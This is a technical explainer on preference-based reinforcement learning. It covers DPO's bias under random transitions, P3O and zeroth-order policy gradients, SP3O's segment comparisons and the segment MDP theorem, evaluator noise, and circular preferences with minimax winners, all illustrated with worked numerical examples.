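Suppose wind reverses a robot's moves 40 per cent of the time. The sampling policy chooses "up" with probability 0.5, and the new policy chooses it with probability 0.8. In one run the robot chooses "up" twice, and the wind reverses the second move. This run has probability $0.5\times0.6\times0.5\times0.4=0.06$ under the sampling policy and $0.8\times0.6\times0.8\times0.4\approx0.154$ under the new one. The wind's probabilities cancel in the ratio, which is $1.6^2=2.56$ however strong the wind is, so the algorithm doesn't need a model of the environment.

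For two independent trajectories from the sampling policy, the lemma states that

$$J(\pi_1)-J(\pi_2)=\mathbb{E}\Big[w_{\pi_1}(\tau_1)\,w_{\pi_2}(\tau_2)\,\big(R(\tau_1)-R(\tau_2)\big)\Big]+\lambda,$$

where $R$ is the discounted return over $H$ steps and $\lambda$ is the error from stopping there. The proof is short. Each weight averages 1 over the sampling policy's trajectories, and the two trajectories are independent, so

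$$\mathbb{E}\big[w_{\pi_1}(\tau_1)\,w_{\pi_2}(\tau_2)\,R(\tau_1)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[w_{\pi_1}(\tau_1)\,R(\tau_1)\big]\times 1,$$

which is the value of $\pi_1$ over $H$ steps. The term with $R(\tau_2)$ gives the value of $\pi_2$ in the same way.

The lemma's *support condition* requires the sampling policy to give a positive probability to every action that $\pi_1$ or $\pi_2$ might take, because reweighting cannot recover the results of an action that never appears in the data. A policy that gives every action some probability meets this condition, but rare actions can still make the estimate unreliable. If the sampling policy takes an action once in 1,000 tries and the new policy takes it half the time, its ratio is 500. About 90 per cent of batches of 100 tries will miss that action, and in the rest it will dominate the estimate.

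The truncation error $\lambda$ arises because the lemma concerns runs that never end. With rewards between 0 and 1, the part of the return after step $H$ is at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$. Assmus and colleagues bound the error in the difference by twice this amount. For $\gamma=0.99$, the missing part of one return is at most 37 out of a possible 100 after 100 steps, and at most 0.004 after 1,000 steps. For $\gamma=0.999$, it can be 368 out of 1,000 after 1,000 steps. The lemma's statement gives the error only as $O(\gamma^H)$, which omits the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$. A task that ends after $H$ steps has no truncation error.

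### Why DPO's solution needs a known next state

DPO can do without a reward model because of a formula that gives the reward in terms of the best policy. For a single prompt, the policy that maximises the reward minus the KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for $r$ leaves a term in $Z(x)$ that nobody can compute, but it is the same for both answers and cancels from their reward difference.

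Rafailov and colleagues extended this to tokens. When the next state $s'$ follows with certainty from $s$ and $a$, the best policy satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+V^*(s')-V^*(s).$$

Here $V^*$ is the best achievable value after subtracting the KL penalty. Over a complete answer the intermediate values cancel and the final one is zero, which leaves

$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)=V^*(s_1)+\beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

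The term $V^*(s_1)$ also drops out of a comparison if both answers start from the same prompt.

With random transitions, $V^*(s')$ in the first equation becomes an average over the possible next states. The values along a run then no longer cancel, and the sum of rewards gains the term

$$\sum_t\Big(V^*(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big]\Big).$$

This term measures luck, meaning how much better the resulting states were than those the same actions lead to on average. DPO's loss omits it and so treats lucky outcomes as the result of the policy's choices. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) finds a similar leftover term when DPO is applied to conversations with several turns. The term is zero when replies come from deterministic tools, but not when they come from a person or another language model. In those cases, the loss is biased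 and can't lead to the best policy. The paper suggests estimating the term by sampling and adding it to the loss as a margin.

Suppose a policy chooses between a safe action with a return of 0 and a gamble that returns +2 three times out of four and −10 otherwise. The gamble has an average return of −1. If the base model picks either action half the time and $\beta=1$, the best policy gambles 27 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, the gamble wins 66 per cent of comparisons with the safe action, because the evaluator usually sees it return +2. The policy that minimizes DPO's loss therefore gambles 66 per cent of the time.

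The problem comes from combining DPO's loss with preferences based on returns. If evaluators judged by regret, they would compare the actions' advantages, which already average over chance outcomes. The left side of the equation for $\pi^*$ is such an advantage, so the leftover term would disappear. Rafailov and colleagues point to an earlier method, Contrastive Preference Learning, that uses the regret model to apply a DPO-like loss to general Markov decision processes. Another option is to learn a reward model. Zhu and colleagues give a guarantee for learning a linear reward from comparisons of single answers, and they extend it to comparisons of whole trajectories with random transitions.

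### Treating a trajectory as one action

P3O does not use the formula for the best policy. Its derivation needs only that the probabilities of all answers sum to 1 and that the sampling policy can produce every answer the new policy can. Both conditions can hold for trajectories too. Replacing the probability of an answer with $P_\pi(\tau)$ gives

$$\nabla J=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R(\tau_1)-R(\tau_2)\big)\,w_{\pi_\theta}(\tau_1)\,w_{\pi_\theta}(\tau_2)\,\nabla\log\frac{P_{\pi_\theta}(\tau_1)}{P_{\pi_\theta}(\tau_2)}\Big].$$

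The environment's probabilities drop out of the weights, as in the lemma, and out of the gradient of the logarithm, as in the ordinary policy gradient. This leaves the sum of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ over the first trajectory minus the same sum over the second. Random transitions therefore do not bias P3O's unclipped gradient.

If $\pi_1$ is the policy under training and $\pi_2$ is a frozen copy of it, differentiating the lemma's estimate gives P3O's gradient before the symmetrising step. Wu and colleagues derived P3O only for contextual bandits, as Assmus and colleagues say. But Assmus and colleagues' own argument extends P3O beyond bandits, and they ran it on whole robot trajectories as a baseline.

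Assmus and colleagues also object that P3O requires both trajectories to start in the same state. The gradient above doesn't require this if the two starting states are drawn independently from $d_0$. But a shared start reduces noise and preserves P3O's invariance to a reward shift that depends on the starting state.

However, the size of the return difference must be accurate. In the gambling example, the true differences of +2 and −10 average −1, so P3O learns to gamble less. If the algorithm records only +1 or −1 for each verdict, the average is +0.32 and it learns to gamble more. A panel of 50 may not fix this. With $\kappa=1$, the panel is nearly always unanimous about the 10-point loss, and adding half a vote to each side gives an estimated difference of about 4.6. The average is then roughly $0.75\times2-0.25\times4.6=+0.35$, which still has the wrong sign. P3O's gradient can handle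 random transitions, but the votes may not measure rare large losses accurately enough for this to work.

### Why long trajectories are hard

The weight $w$ is a product of $H$ ratios, and small differences accumulate. Suppose each step's log-ratio is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, independently of the others. The weight must average 1, so its second moment is

$$\mathbb{E}[w^2]=e^{H\sigma^2}.$$

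A second moment of 1 would mean that all trajectories count equally. Dividing the number of trajectories by the second moment gives a rough estimate of how many equally weighted trajectories would provide the same amount of information.

| Standard deviation of each step's log-ratio | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.49 |
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.28 | 12.2 |
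| 0.10 | 1.22 | 2.72 | 22,000 |

When the log-ratio at each step has a standard deviation of 0.05, the typical action is only about 5 per cent more or less likely than before. Over 1,000 steps, however, 1,000 trajectories have an effective sample size of about 82, and fewer than 6 per cent of them carry half the total weight. A pair has two weights, and if both policies have moved this far, the second moment of the product of those weights is about 148, compared with 1.1 for 20 steps. In practice, the same network sets the action probabilities at every step, so the log-ratios may be positively correlated, which would make the trajectory weights more extreme.

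Clipping limits the effect of extreme weights but can stop learning early. P3O's upper limit on the ratio for a whole trajectory is 1.2, which a 1,000-step trajectory reaches when its actions become 0.018 per cent more likely on average. In the example with a standard deviation of 0.05, only about 8 per cent of trajectories have weights between 0.8 and 1.2.

Some of the noise remains even at the start of a round, when every weight is 1. The return difference multiplies the gradient of every action in the run, even though it includes rewards earned before that action. The ordinary policy gradient drops those earlier rewards. The whole-trajectory form keeps them, which adds noise to the estimate but no bias. In the robot tests, as the horizon grew, P3O's reward per step stayed level on two robots and fell on a third.

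Shortening the run makes the weights more stable but increases the truncation error, which could be a large part of the return at 100 steps and $\gamma=0.99$. Long runs are also tedious to judge, and Assmus and colleagues give the example of comparing hours of driving. SP3O instead compares short segments and relies on the evaluator to account for what happens afterward.

### Comparing a policy with a perturbed copy

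The zeroth-order policy gradient (ZPG) of Zhang and Ying avoids probability ratios by collecting new trajectories from both of the policies it compares. "Zeroth-order" means that it estimates a slope from differences in value, without differentiating the policy. Like Sign-SZPO, it nudges a copy of the policy a distance $\mu$ in a random direction $v$ of length 1. The original and the copy produce $N$ pairs of trajectories, and $M$ evaluators judge each pair. ZPG converts the share $p_n$ that prefers the copy's trajectory into a return difference, and then moves the original policy's $d$ parameters along

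$$\hat g=\frac{d}{\mu}\Big[\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathrm{logistic}^{-1}(p_n)\Big]\,v.$$

The average in brackets estimates how much better the copy is, and dividing by $\mu$ turns it into a slope. The factor $d$ compensates for measuring the slope in only one direction out of $d$. None of this requires deterministic transitions, a shared starting state or a reward that is a sum over steps.

A unanimous vote would give an infinite difference, so Zhang and Ying trim the vote share to keep every difference from exceeding $H$, the largest that their assumptions allow. This cap can be loose. With 1,000 evaluators and $H=20$, a vote of 999 to 1 gives a difference of 6.9, while a unanimous vote gives 20.

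ZPG is weak because it reduces all $N\times M$ judgements to one number per update, the slope along $v$. With 10,000 parameters, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.01 with the true gradient. P3O differentiates the policy, so each pair contributes to the gradient for every parameter. Assmus and colleagues similarly argue that zeroth-order methods converge more slowly, especially for large networks.

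ZPG does come with a guarantee. After $T$ updates, the expected squared length of the gradient, at a policy picked at random from those visited, is at most of order

$$H\,\frac{d}{T}+d^2\Big(\frac{\log M}{M}\Big)^{1/2}+H\Big(\frac{d^3}{N}\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The three terms come from the limited numbers of updates, votes and trajectories. The guarantee requires a smooth value function, a known link and a panel of at least on the order of $H^2$ evaluators. The nudge also can't be too small, because the algorithm divides the error in the votes by $\mu$, and that error doesn't shrink with $\mu$.

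A small gradient means that the policy is near a point where small changes bring little improvement, which may be far from the best policy. To bring the squared gradient down to $\epsilon$, the bound on the number of judgements is

$$O\!\left(\frac{d^8H^3}{\epsilon^5}\log\frac{d}{\epsilon}\right).$$

Ignoring the logarithm, doubling the horizon multiplies this bound by 8, halving $\epsilon$ by 32, and doubling the number of parameters by 256. The bound covers the worst case, and real problems may need far fewer judgements, but it is little reassurance for large networks.

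Zhang and Ying tested ZPG on a 5 × 5 grid with 20 steps per run, where each move had a 40 per cent chance of going the opposite way. For every update, 1,000 simulated evaluators judged each of 1,000 pairs of runs. A variant that changes only some of the parameters at a time has the same theoretical convergence rate.

| Method | Final average return |
|---|---|
| ZPG | 1.94 ± 0.09 |
| ZPG, some parameters at a time | 1.91 ± 0.09 |
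| Reward model and PPO | 1.80 ± 0.09 |
| Online DPO | 1.71 ± 0.09 |
| DPO | −4.13 ± 0.09 |

ZPG's lead over PPO is small, and their intervals overlap. Zhang and Ying say DPO failed because it assumes deterministic transitions and because it had to stay close to a poor reference policy. The reference policy probably mattered more, since online DPO makes the same assumption about transitions and finished only 0.23 behind ZPG. The theoretical bias in DPO's loss did not prevent useful learning on this grid.

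In another test, the evaluators' preferences followed a different link function, which ZPG was given. Reducing the panel from 1,000 evaluators to 100 changed ZPG's return from 2.13 to 2.02 and the variant's from 1.90 to 2.16, so the smaller panel did not clearly harm the final policy. But the returns fluctuated more during training, which Zhang and Ying attribute partly to the lack of a KL penalty on each update. Assuming the number of pairs stayed the same, even the smaller panel made 100,000 judgements per update, and Zhang and Ying suggest replacing human evaluators with AI feedback.

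## Comparing short segments instead of whole trajectories

SP3O cuts trajectories into segments of $L$ steps, which are quicker to judge and need shorter products of probability ratios. But the evaluator has to judge part of an unfinished run, often against part of another run that began somewhere else.

### Why evaluators see short clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from people's comparisons of clips lasting one or two seconds. People took three to five seconds to compare an average pair. Earlier studies had asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as those studies but used less than ten times as much human time. They also found that people compared clips nearly as fast as single states, and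 that clips were much more useful for training. Longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame.

Assmus and colleagues add an argument about information. They claim that yes-or-no verdicts on many short segments are worth more than verdicts on a few long ones of the same total length. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, prove something close to this. In their model, an evaluator gives each segment a thumbs up or down instead of comparing two segments, and the probability of a thumbs up is the logistic function of the segment's total reward. The algorithm learns the rewards from these ratings. The upper limit on the reward it loses while learning contains the factor

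$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{2m}\Big),$$

where $H$ is the horizon, $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step and $m$ is the number of segments per trajectory. With $H=100$ and $r_{\max}=0.5$, this factor is about 72 billion for one segment, 148 for five and 3.5 for twenty. Long segments can have large totals, for which the logistic curve is almost flat, so good and slightly worse behaviour both get a thumbs up nearly every time. Du and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid an exponential factor of this kind on every problem. In their simulations, with nine states and five actions, the losses fell rapidly as the number of segments rose.

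The benefit almost disappears if the evaluator reports each segment's total reward as a number. More segments give more reports, but each report covers less of the trajectory, and the two effects cancel.

This result only partly supports SP3O. In SP3O's preference model, a segment's score includes the future after the segment ends, so shortening the segment does not reduce its score. With the constants from the robot tests, a difference of one unit per step in average reward produces a scaled gap of about 10 whether $L$ is 5 or 50. Shorter segments give SP3O more preference labels and shorter products of ratios, but the labels are no less lopsided.

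### The SP3O loop

SP3O repeats these steps:

1. The sampling policy produces a batch of trajectories, each $H$ steps long.
2. The algorithm cuts each trajectory into $H/L$ segments that do not overlap.
3. It draws pairs of different segments at random. A segment that begins $jL$ steps into its run has weight $\gamma^{jL}$, so early segments come up more often.
4. A panel gives $M$ verdicts on each pair, and the algorithm converts the share of votes into the return difference $D$.
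5. The policy takes several gradient steps on SP3O's clipped loss, using the same pairs and votes each time.
6. The updated policy becomes the sampling policy, and the loop starts again with new trajectories.

With $\gamma=0.99$, $L=20$ and $H=1{,}000$, the opening segment accounts for 18 per cent of the draws from a trajectory, and the second half of the trajectory for less than 1 per cent. In their robot experiments, Assmus and colleagues instead drew all segments with equal probability, because this was simpler and because they scored the final policies by total undiscounted reward.

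Runs stop at the horizon, so a segment that ends 900 steps before it has far more time left to collect rewards than one that ends 100 steps before it. The simulated evaluator therefore counted only the next 100 steps for both.

Comparing short segments takes many more verdicts than comparing whole trajectories. In the robot experiments, each update began with ten trajectories, which form 45 pairs. At a horizon of 1,000, judging those pairs means watching 90,000 steps. Assmus and colleagues allowed SP3O the same number of steps, which makes 2,250 pairs when $L=20$. At 50 verdicts per pair, SP3O needs 112,500 verdicts per update, compared with 2,250 for whole trajectories. If each verdict took a person four seconds, one update would take 125 hours of human time, and training lasted 100 updates. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons for the whole training of a simulated robot,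 because their reward model could reuse old comparisons. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that SP3O suits only settings where feedback is easy to obtain, and they suggest using AI feedback or a fixed rule as the evaluator.

### The segment MDP

Improving segments could be a different goal from improving whole trajectories, because a policy might learn to make the next 20 steps look good but leave itself in a bad position. Assmus and colleagues rule this out by treating each segment as a complete run of a Markov decision process they call the *segment MDP*. It has the same states, actions and transitions as the original problem but lasts only $L$ steps. Two further changes make it equivalent to the original problem for training.

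Its starting states come from the places where the sampling policy's segments begin:

$$d_0'(s)=(1-\gamma^L)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{kL}\,P\big(s_{kL+1}=s\mid\pi_{\text{old}}\big).$$

Its rewards are the ordinary ones until the last step, where the policy receives the value of everything that would follow:

$$r'_k(s,a)=\begin{cases}r(s,a), & k<L,\\[2pt] Q^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s,a), & k=L.\end{cases}$$

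Let $J'$ be a policy's expected return in the segment MDP. The theorem is that, when $\pi_\theta=\pi_{\text{old}}$,

$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma^L}\,\nabla_\theta J'(\pi_\theta).$$

The proof uses the policy gradient theorem, which expresses the gradient as a sum over states and actions. Each term is the product of the state's discounted visit frequency under the policy, the action's value $Q$, and the gradient of the action's log-probability. It is therefore enough to show that $Q$ and the visit frequencies are the same in both problems.

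The values match because the last reward in a segment, $Q^{\pi_{\text{old}}}$, stands for all later rewards. If the sampling policy takes an action three steps before the end of a segment, it collects the ordinary rewards for the remaining steps and then $Q^{\pi_{\text{old}}}$. The expected total is exactly the action's value in the original problem.

The visits match because the segments cover the trajectory without gaps or overlaps. With $L=2$, the first segment covers steps 1 and 2 with weights $(1-\gamma^2)$ and $(1-\gamma^2)\gamma$, and the second covers steps 3 and 4 with weights $(1-\gamma^2)\gamma^2$ and $(1-\gamma^2)\gamma^3$. Each step's weight is its ordinary discount weight times $1-\gamma^2$, or times $1-\gamma^L$ for general $L$. The two gradients therefore point in the same direction and differ only by this factor.

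For $\gamma=0.99$, the original gradient is 20.4 times the segment gradient when $L=5$, 5.5 times when $L=20$ and 2.5 times when $L=50$. This multiplier affects only the step size, which SP3O changes anyway when it rescales the return differences.

SP3O's loss also subtracts the value of a second, fixed policy, which leaves this gradient unchanged.

### When the theorem holds

The policy equals the sampling policy only at the start of a round. The robot experiments made five passes over each batch, so most updates took place after the policy had moved. It is still possible to work out what the unclipped loss optimises at that point. For any policy $\pi$,

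$$J'(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s_1\sim d_0',\,\pi}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\gamma^{k-1}r(s_k,a_k)+\gamma^{L-1}Q^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s_L,a_L)\Big].$$

This is the value of starting where the old policy's segments start, following the new policy for $L$ steps, and then returning to the old one. With $L=1$, it is PPO's surrogate objective before clipping, apart from a baseline. The states come from the old policy, and the ratio corrects only the choice of action. Longer segments correct more, because the ratios also account for how the new policy's early actions change later states in the segment. However, the product of the ratios also becomes noisier. The segment length therefore balances PPO's error about states against the unstable weights of whole trajectories.

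The theorem also requires evaluators to judge the future correctly, because its final reward is the exact value $Q^{\pi_{\text{old}}}$ and SP3O has only the evaluators' estimate of it. Errors that average to zero for each state and action only add noise to the gradient, but errors that consistently favour some actions change its direction. If evaluators expect a fast but unstable gait to keep working, the policy will learn that gait even when it usually ends in a fall.

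The theorem also requires the discounted draws, but the robot experiments used equal draws instead. It requires accurate values of $D$ as well, and a unanimous panel cannot provide them.

The theorem does not cover the clip, because the theorem stops applying once the policy moves away from the sampling policy, and the clip has no effect before then.

### How long should a segment be?

Assmus and colleagues analyse the choice of $L$ through the error in estimating $J'$ from a fixed number of steps, $N$. They assume independent segments and rewards between 0 and 1, and count $N/(2L)$ segments. The estimate is the average of the segments' scores, and each score contains an evaluator's error of at most $\nu$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

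$$\big|\hat J'-J'\big|\le\nu\,\gamma^{L-1}+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L}{N}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

The square-root term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of bounded quantities can differ from its expected value. It grows with $L$ because there are fewer segments to average when each one is longer. The other term shrinks with $L$ because the evaluator's guess concerns a more distant future, which discounting gives less weight.

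With $\gamma=0.99$, $N=20{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the square-root term is $1.358\sqrt L$. No return can exceed 100, so evaluator errors of 10 and 50 are 10% and 50% of the full range.

| Segment length $L$ | Sampling error | Total for $\nu=10$ | Total for $\nu=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 11.4 | 51.4 |
| 20 | 6.1 | 14.3 | 47.4 |
| 50 | 9.6 | 15.7 | 40.2 |
| 100 | 13.6 | 17.3 | 32.1 |
| 245 | 21.3 | 22.1 | 25.6 |
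| 500 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 30.7 |

For $\nu=50$ the best length is about 245 steps. For $\nu=10$ it is a single step, and each added step makes the bound worse. Assmus and colleagues conclude that $L$ should be neither too small nor too large, but their formula supports this only when evaluators are bad enough at predicting the future. That means $\nu$ above about 19 with these numbers, or above about 9 with the 90,000 steps per update used in the robot experiments.

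For $\gamma=0.99$, the formula's total is lowest either at $L=1$ or at some length above 110, whatever the values of $N$, $\delta$ and $\nu$. Lengths in between are never best because the square root rises fastest when $L$ is small, where discounting has little effect. At $L=20$, discounting has removed only 17 per cent of the evaluator's error. All three lengths in the main robot experiments (5, 20 and 50) are between 1 and 110.

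The bound is therefore a poor guide to choosing $L$, partly because it assumes that $\nu$ is the same for every length. A person who sees one frame can hardly predict a run as well as someone who has watched 50 steps. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports a human study in which people rated single clips. The researchers found 50-step clips too short to assess behaviour properly, and they limited clips to 200 steps because much longer ones tend to make reward learning harder. If $\nu$ falls as clips get longer, the case for $L=1$ weakens.

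The formula fixes the total number of steps watched, but people also need time to take in what a clip shows. If every short clip takes about the same time to judge, a fixed amount of time yields the same number of judgments whatever the clips' length, and the sampling error no longer grows with $L$. Longer clips then always reduce the bound.

Other simplifications have less predictable effects. The formula concerns the value of a policy, while training uses the gradient. If an evaluator overrates every future by 10 points, the error in the value increases by 10, but the 10 points cancel in each comparison. The formula also leaves out the probability ratios and the voting noise. SP3O's segments are not independent in practice, because each appears in about nine pairs, so the 90,000 steps shown to the panel include only 10,000 distinct ones.

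### The test on HalfCheetah

Assmus and colleagues tested eight segment lengths, from 5 to 40 steps, on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with a horizon of 1,000. They tried each length with six budgets, from about 5,600 to 180,000 steps per update, which is one-sixteenth to twice the budget in their main experiment. They averaged the final policy's value over 4,000 random seeds, compared with 100 in their main experiments, and measured each result relative to the average for its seed.

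The best segment length rose steadily with the budget. The formula also predicts an increase, because a larger $N$ reduces the sampling error and makes longer segments practical. With so many seeds, the trend is unlikely to be due to a few lucky runs.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the explanation behind the formula, that longer segments help because the evaluator's guess about the future matters less. The simulated evaluator added up the discounted rewards that actually followed in the same run, up to a cut-off shared by both segments, instead of guessing them. A segment's score was therefore the discounted reward from its starting point to the cut-off. Lengthening the segment only moved rewards from "future" to "shown", so a given pair of starting points got the same scores at $L=5$ and $L=40$. The length did change the number of pairs, the number of actions that shared one verdict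 and the number of ratios in each product. One or more of these probably produced the trend, but the experiment did not separate them.

### Segments that begin in different places

Wu and colleagues advise against comparing answers to different prompts, because the arbitrary shift $\delta(x)$ makes the gap between their scores meaningless. SP3O, however, compares segments from different states at every update, and in the language-model experiment it paired sentences written for different prompts.

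Collecting two segments that start from the same state requires resetting the system to an earlier state, which some environments do not allow. Christiano and colleagues worked without resets. They concede that different starting states make human comparisons harder to interpret, but their method still learned most of its tasks from people who knew nothing about the algorithm.

The two positions rest on different assumptions about the comparisons used. P3O's reward model is trained without comparisons between prompts, so its data contain no information about the gap in scores between them. SP3O uses such comparisons and assumes that the evaluator judges outcomes from all starting states on one common scale. If so, votes across states reveal the gap that same-prompt votes leave undetermined, because shifting the scores for one state would change the predicted votes against every other state.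 Only a single constant added to all scores would remain undetermined.

People may not use a common scale. Someone comparing a driver on an icy road with a driver on a dry one might make allowances for the ice. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the quality of decisions or the desirability of outcomes, depending on their training and on how the question is put. Suppose an evaluator adds an allowance $b(s)$ that depends only on the starting state. The return difference becomes

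$$D=S(\sigma_1)-S(\sigma_2)+b(s_1)-b(s_2),$$

where $S$ is the score under SP3O's model. The allowance does less harm than one might expect. The starting state is settled before the policy chooses any action in the segment, so $b(s_1)$ acts as a baseline and averages out of the gradient at the start of a round. The same holds for the arbitrary shifts in P3O's reward model. Comparing answers to different prompts would add noise and destroy P3O's invariance, but its unclipped gradient would still be right on average.

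Allowing for the starting state can even help. If the evaluator subtracts the value the policy is expected to achieve from that state, the result is how much better the segment went than expected. PPO computes much the same quantity with its value function. An evaluator who follows SP3O's model exactly makes no such correction, and the starting states can then outweigh the actions. Suppose one segment begins in a state worth 60 and the other in a state worth 40, and the actions in the first segment add 1 point. With the expertise factor of 0.1 from the robot tests, the starting states contribute 2 to $D$ and the actions contribute 0.1. Over many pairs the 2 cancels, since good and bad actions both occur after good starting states, but in any one batch it is noise twenty times as large as the signal.

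Making allowances for trouble the policy itself caused is more harmful. If a robot stumbles during a segment and the evaluator gives it credit for recovering well, that allowance depends on the policy's actions and no longer averages out. The policy may learn to stumble and recover.

Neither of SP3O's experiments tested the assumption of a common scale, because the robots' rewards and the toxicity classifier's scores put every segment on one scale by construction.

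### Pairs that are too similar or too different

Segments also have to differ enough for people to tell them apart. Mu and colleagues showed this in tests with 50-step clips lasting 1.5 seconds, in which the labellers answered 60 questions for each size of difference. The labellers were the researchers, who knew the tasks and had written instructions for breaking ties, so newcomers might well make more mistakes.

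To measure how common overly similar pairs are, Mu and colleagues used a simulated evaluator that answers at random when two trajectories differ in return by less than 30 per cent of the recent average. When they chose pairs on which several reward models disagreed, the evaluator could tell apart only 24 to 36 per cent of them across four tasks. Their method, S-EPOA, first trains the policy on a range of distinct behaviours, then favours pairs from behaviours with different predicted returns. This raised the share to between 29 and 48 per cent. SP3O could not use this selection rule directly, because the predicted returns come from a reward model. Choosing pairs by their expected difference would also replace the random draws that the segment theorem relies on.

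A close pair is less of a problem for a panel than for a single evaluator. Fifty people who cannot see a difference will split roughly evenly, which gives a $D$ near zero and a small update, whereas a single verdict gives a full-sized update in a random direction. But the panel's $D$ is still noisy, with a standard error of 0.28 for 50 votes on two equally good segments. SP3O rescales all return differences to a standard deviation of 1, so in the extreme case where every pair is a tie, it multiplies this noise by 3.5.

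When the two members of a pair differ greatly, near-unanimous verdicts become a problem again. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard error of $D$ is smallest relative to $D$ when $D$ is about 2.4 and 92 per cent of verdicts go the same way. With fifty verdicts, the standard error is then roughly a fifth of $D$. If the true $D$ is 0.2, the same number of verdicts gives a standard error 1.4 times as large as $D$.

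Human lapses reduce the information further. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because careless mistakes do not disappear when the difference is large. On that assumption, the better segment gets only 95 per cent of the votes on average even in the clearest pair, and the inverse logistic function turns 95 per cent into 2.9. A true difference of 3 would come out as about 2.3, and one of 10 as 2.9. SP3O's formula for $D$ does not correct for such lapses, so with human evaluators it would treat a disaster as only slightly worse than an ordinary mistake.

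## Preferences that no reward function can express

P3O and SP3O both assume that each answer or segment has a score, and that evaluators tend to prefer the one with the higher score. Some preferences fit no set of scores, even when evaluators make no mistakes. HPI-Clip keeps PPO's clipped objective but drops this assumption.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose three robots have these marks for distance, speed and stability, where 3 is the best.

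| Robot | Distance | Speed | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

If an evaluator picks the robot that is better on two of the three features, they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Colaço Carr and colleagues take this rule from a 1954 paper by May and call such circular preferences *nontransitive*.

A group's majority preferences can also form a cycle when every member is consistent. If each column of the table is one person's opinion, the first person ranks the robots A, B, C, the second C, A, B and the third B, C, A. Two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This cycle is known as Condorcet's paradox. An option that beats every other option in a majority vote is a *Condorcet winner*, and these robots have none. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves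 that there is a cycle whenever there is no Condorcet winner. But a cycle doesn't rule out a Condorcet winner, since a fourth robot could beat all three while the cycle among them remains.

The evidence for cycles within one person's preferences is weaker. *Risky decision making* calls the claimed cases inconclusive, because the same data could come from people whose preferences vary between trials or who sometimes answer by mistake. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), however, cites studies that found cycles in human preference data. Cycles are rare in real elections, so how much they matter for training is an open question.

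### What a reward model does with a circle

A reward function for the three robots would need $r(A)>r(B)>r(C)>r(A)$, which is impossible. The Bradley–Terry model also requires the return differences around any loop to add up to zero. In this vote, each difference is $\ln 2\approx0.69$, so they add up to about 2.08. If the data contain the same number of comparisons for each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three robots the same score and predicts an even split for each pair.

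Uneven votes cause a worse problem, because the fitted scores can contradict a majority preference. Suppose A beats B with 70 per cent of the votes, B beats C with 60 per cent and C beats A with 60 per cent. The best fit gives A a score of 0.13, C a score of 0 and B a score of −0.13. These scores predict that A will beat C 53 per cent of the time, but A wins only 40 per cent. PPO with these scores and no KL penalty would learn to choose A every time, even though most evaluators prefer C to A.

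*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) adds that a tiny difference between two scores can completely change the best policy. Noise in the reward model's training data may then determine which option wins.

### A policy that no other policy beats on average

No single robot is best in this example, but a random choice can be. Let the preference margin be the share of votes minus one half, so that A has a margin of 0.2 over B, B has 0.1 over C, and C has 0.1 over A. Choose A a quarter of the time, B a quarter and C half. The average margins against each possible opponent are

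- against A: $0.25\times0+0.25\times(-0.2)+0.5\times0.1=0$
- against B: $0.25\times0.2+0.25\times0+0.5\times(-0.1)=0$
- against C: $0.25\times(-0.1)+0.25\times0.1+0.5\times0=0$

Any other policy is a mixture of these three opponents, so none can beat this one on average. This policy chooses A, the robot with the highest Bradley–Terry score, only a quarter of the time.

Swamy and colleagues call such a policy a *minimax winner*. It is also called a *von Neumann winner* or a *maximal lottery* because researchers in different fields rediscovered it, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) notes that one always exists, by the minimax theorem of game theory. When there is a strict Condorcet winner, the minimax winner always chooses it.

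Swamy and colleagues also present the minimax winner as a protection for divided populations. They worry that a reward model trained on an evenly split population will favour one option almost exclusively and leave half the people dissatisfied. The minimax winner resolves cycles by randomising, but it does not guarantee that a minority's preferred option is ever chosen. If 51 per cent prefer the first of two options, the minimax winner always picks that option. At exactly 50 per cent, every policy is a minimax winner, including one that always picks the same option.

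### The Markov decision contest

Colaço Carr and colleagues extend this idea to problems where actions change the state. Their *Markov decision contest* is a Markov decision process in which a preference margin $M((s,a),(s',a'))$ replaces the reward function. The margin compares one state-action pair with another.

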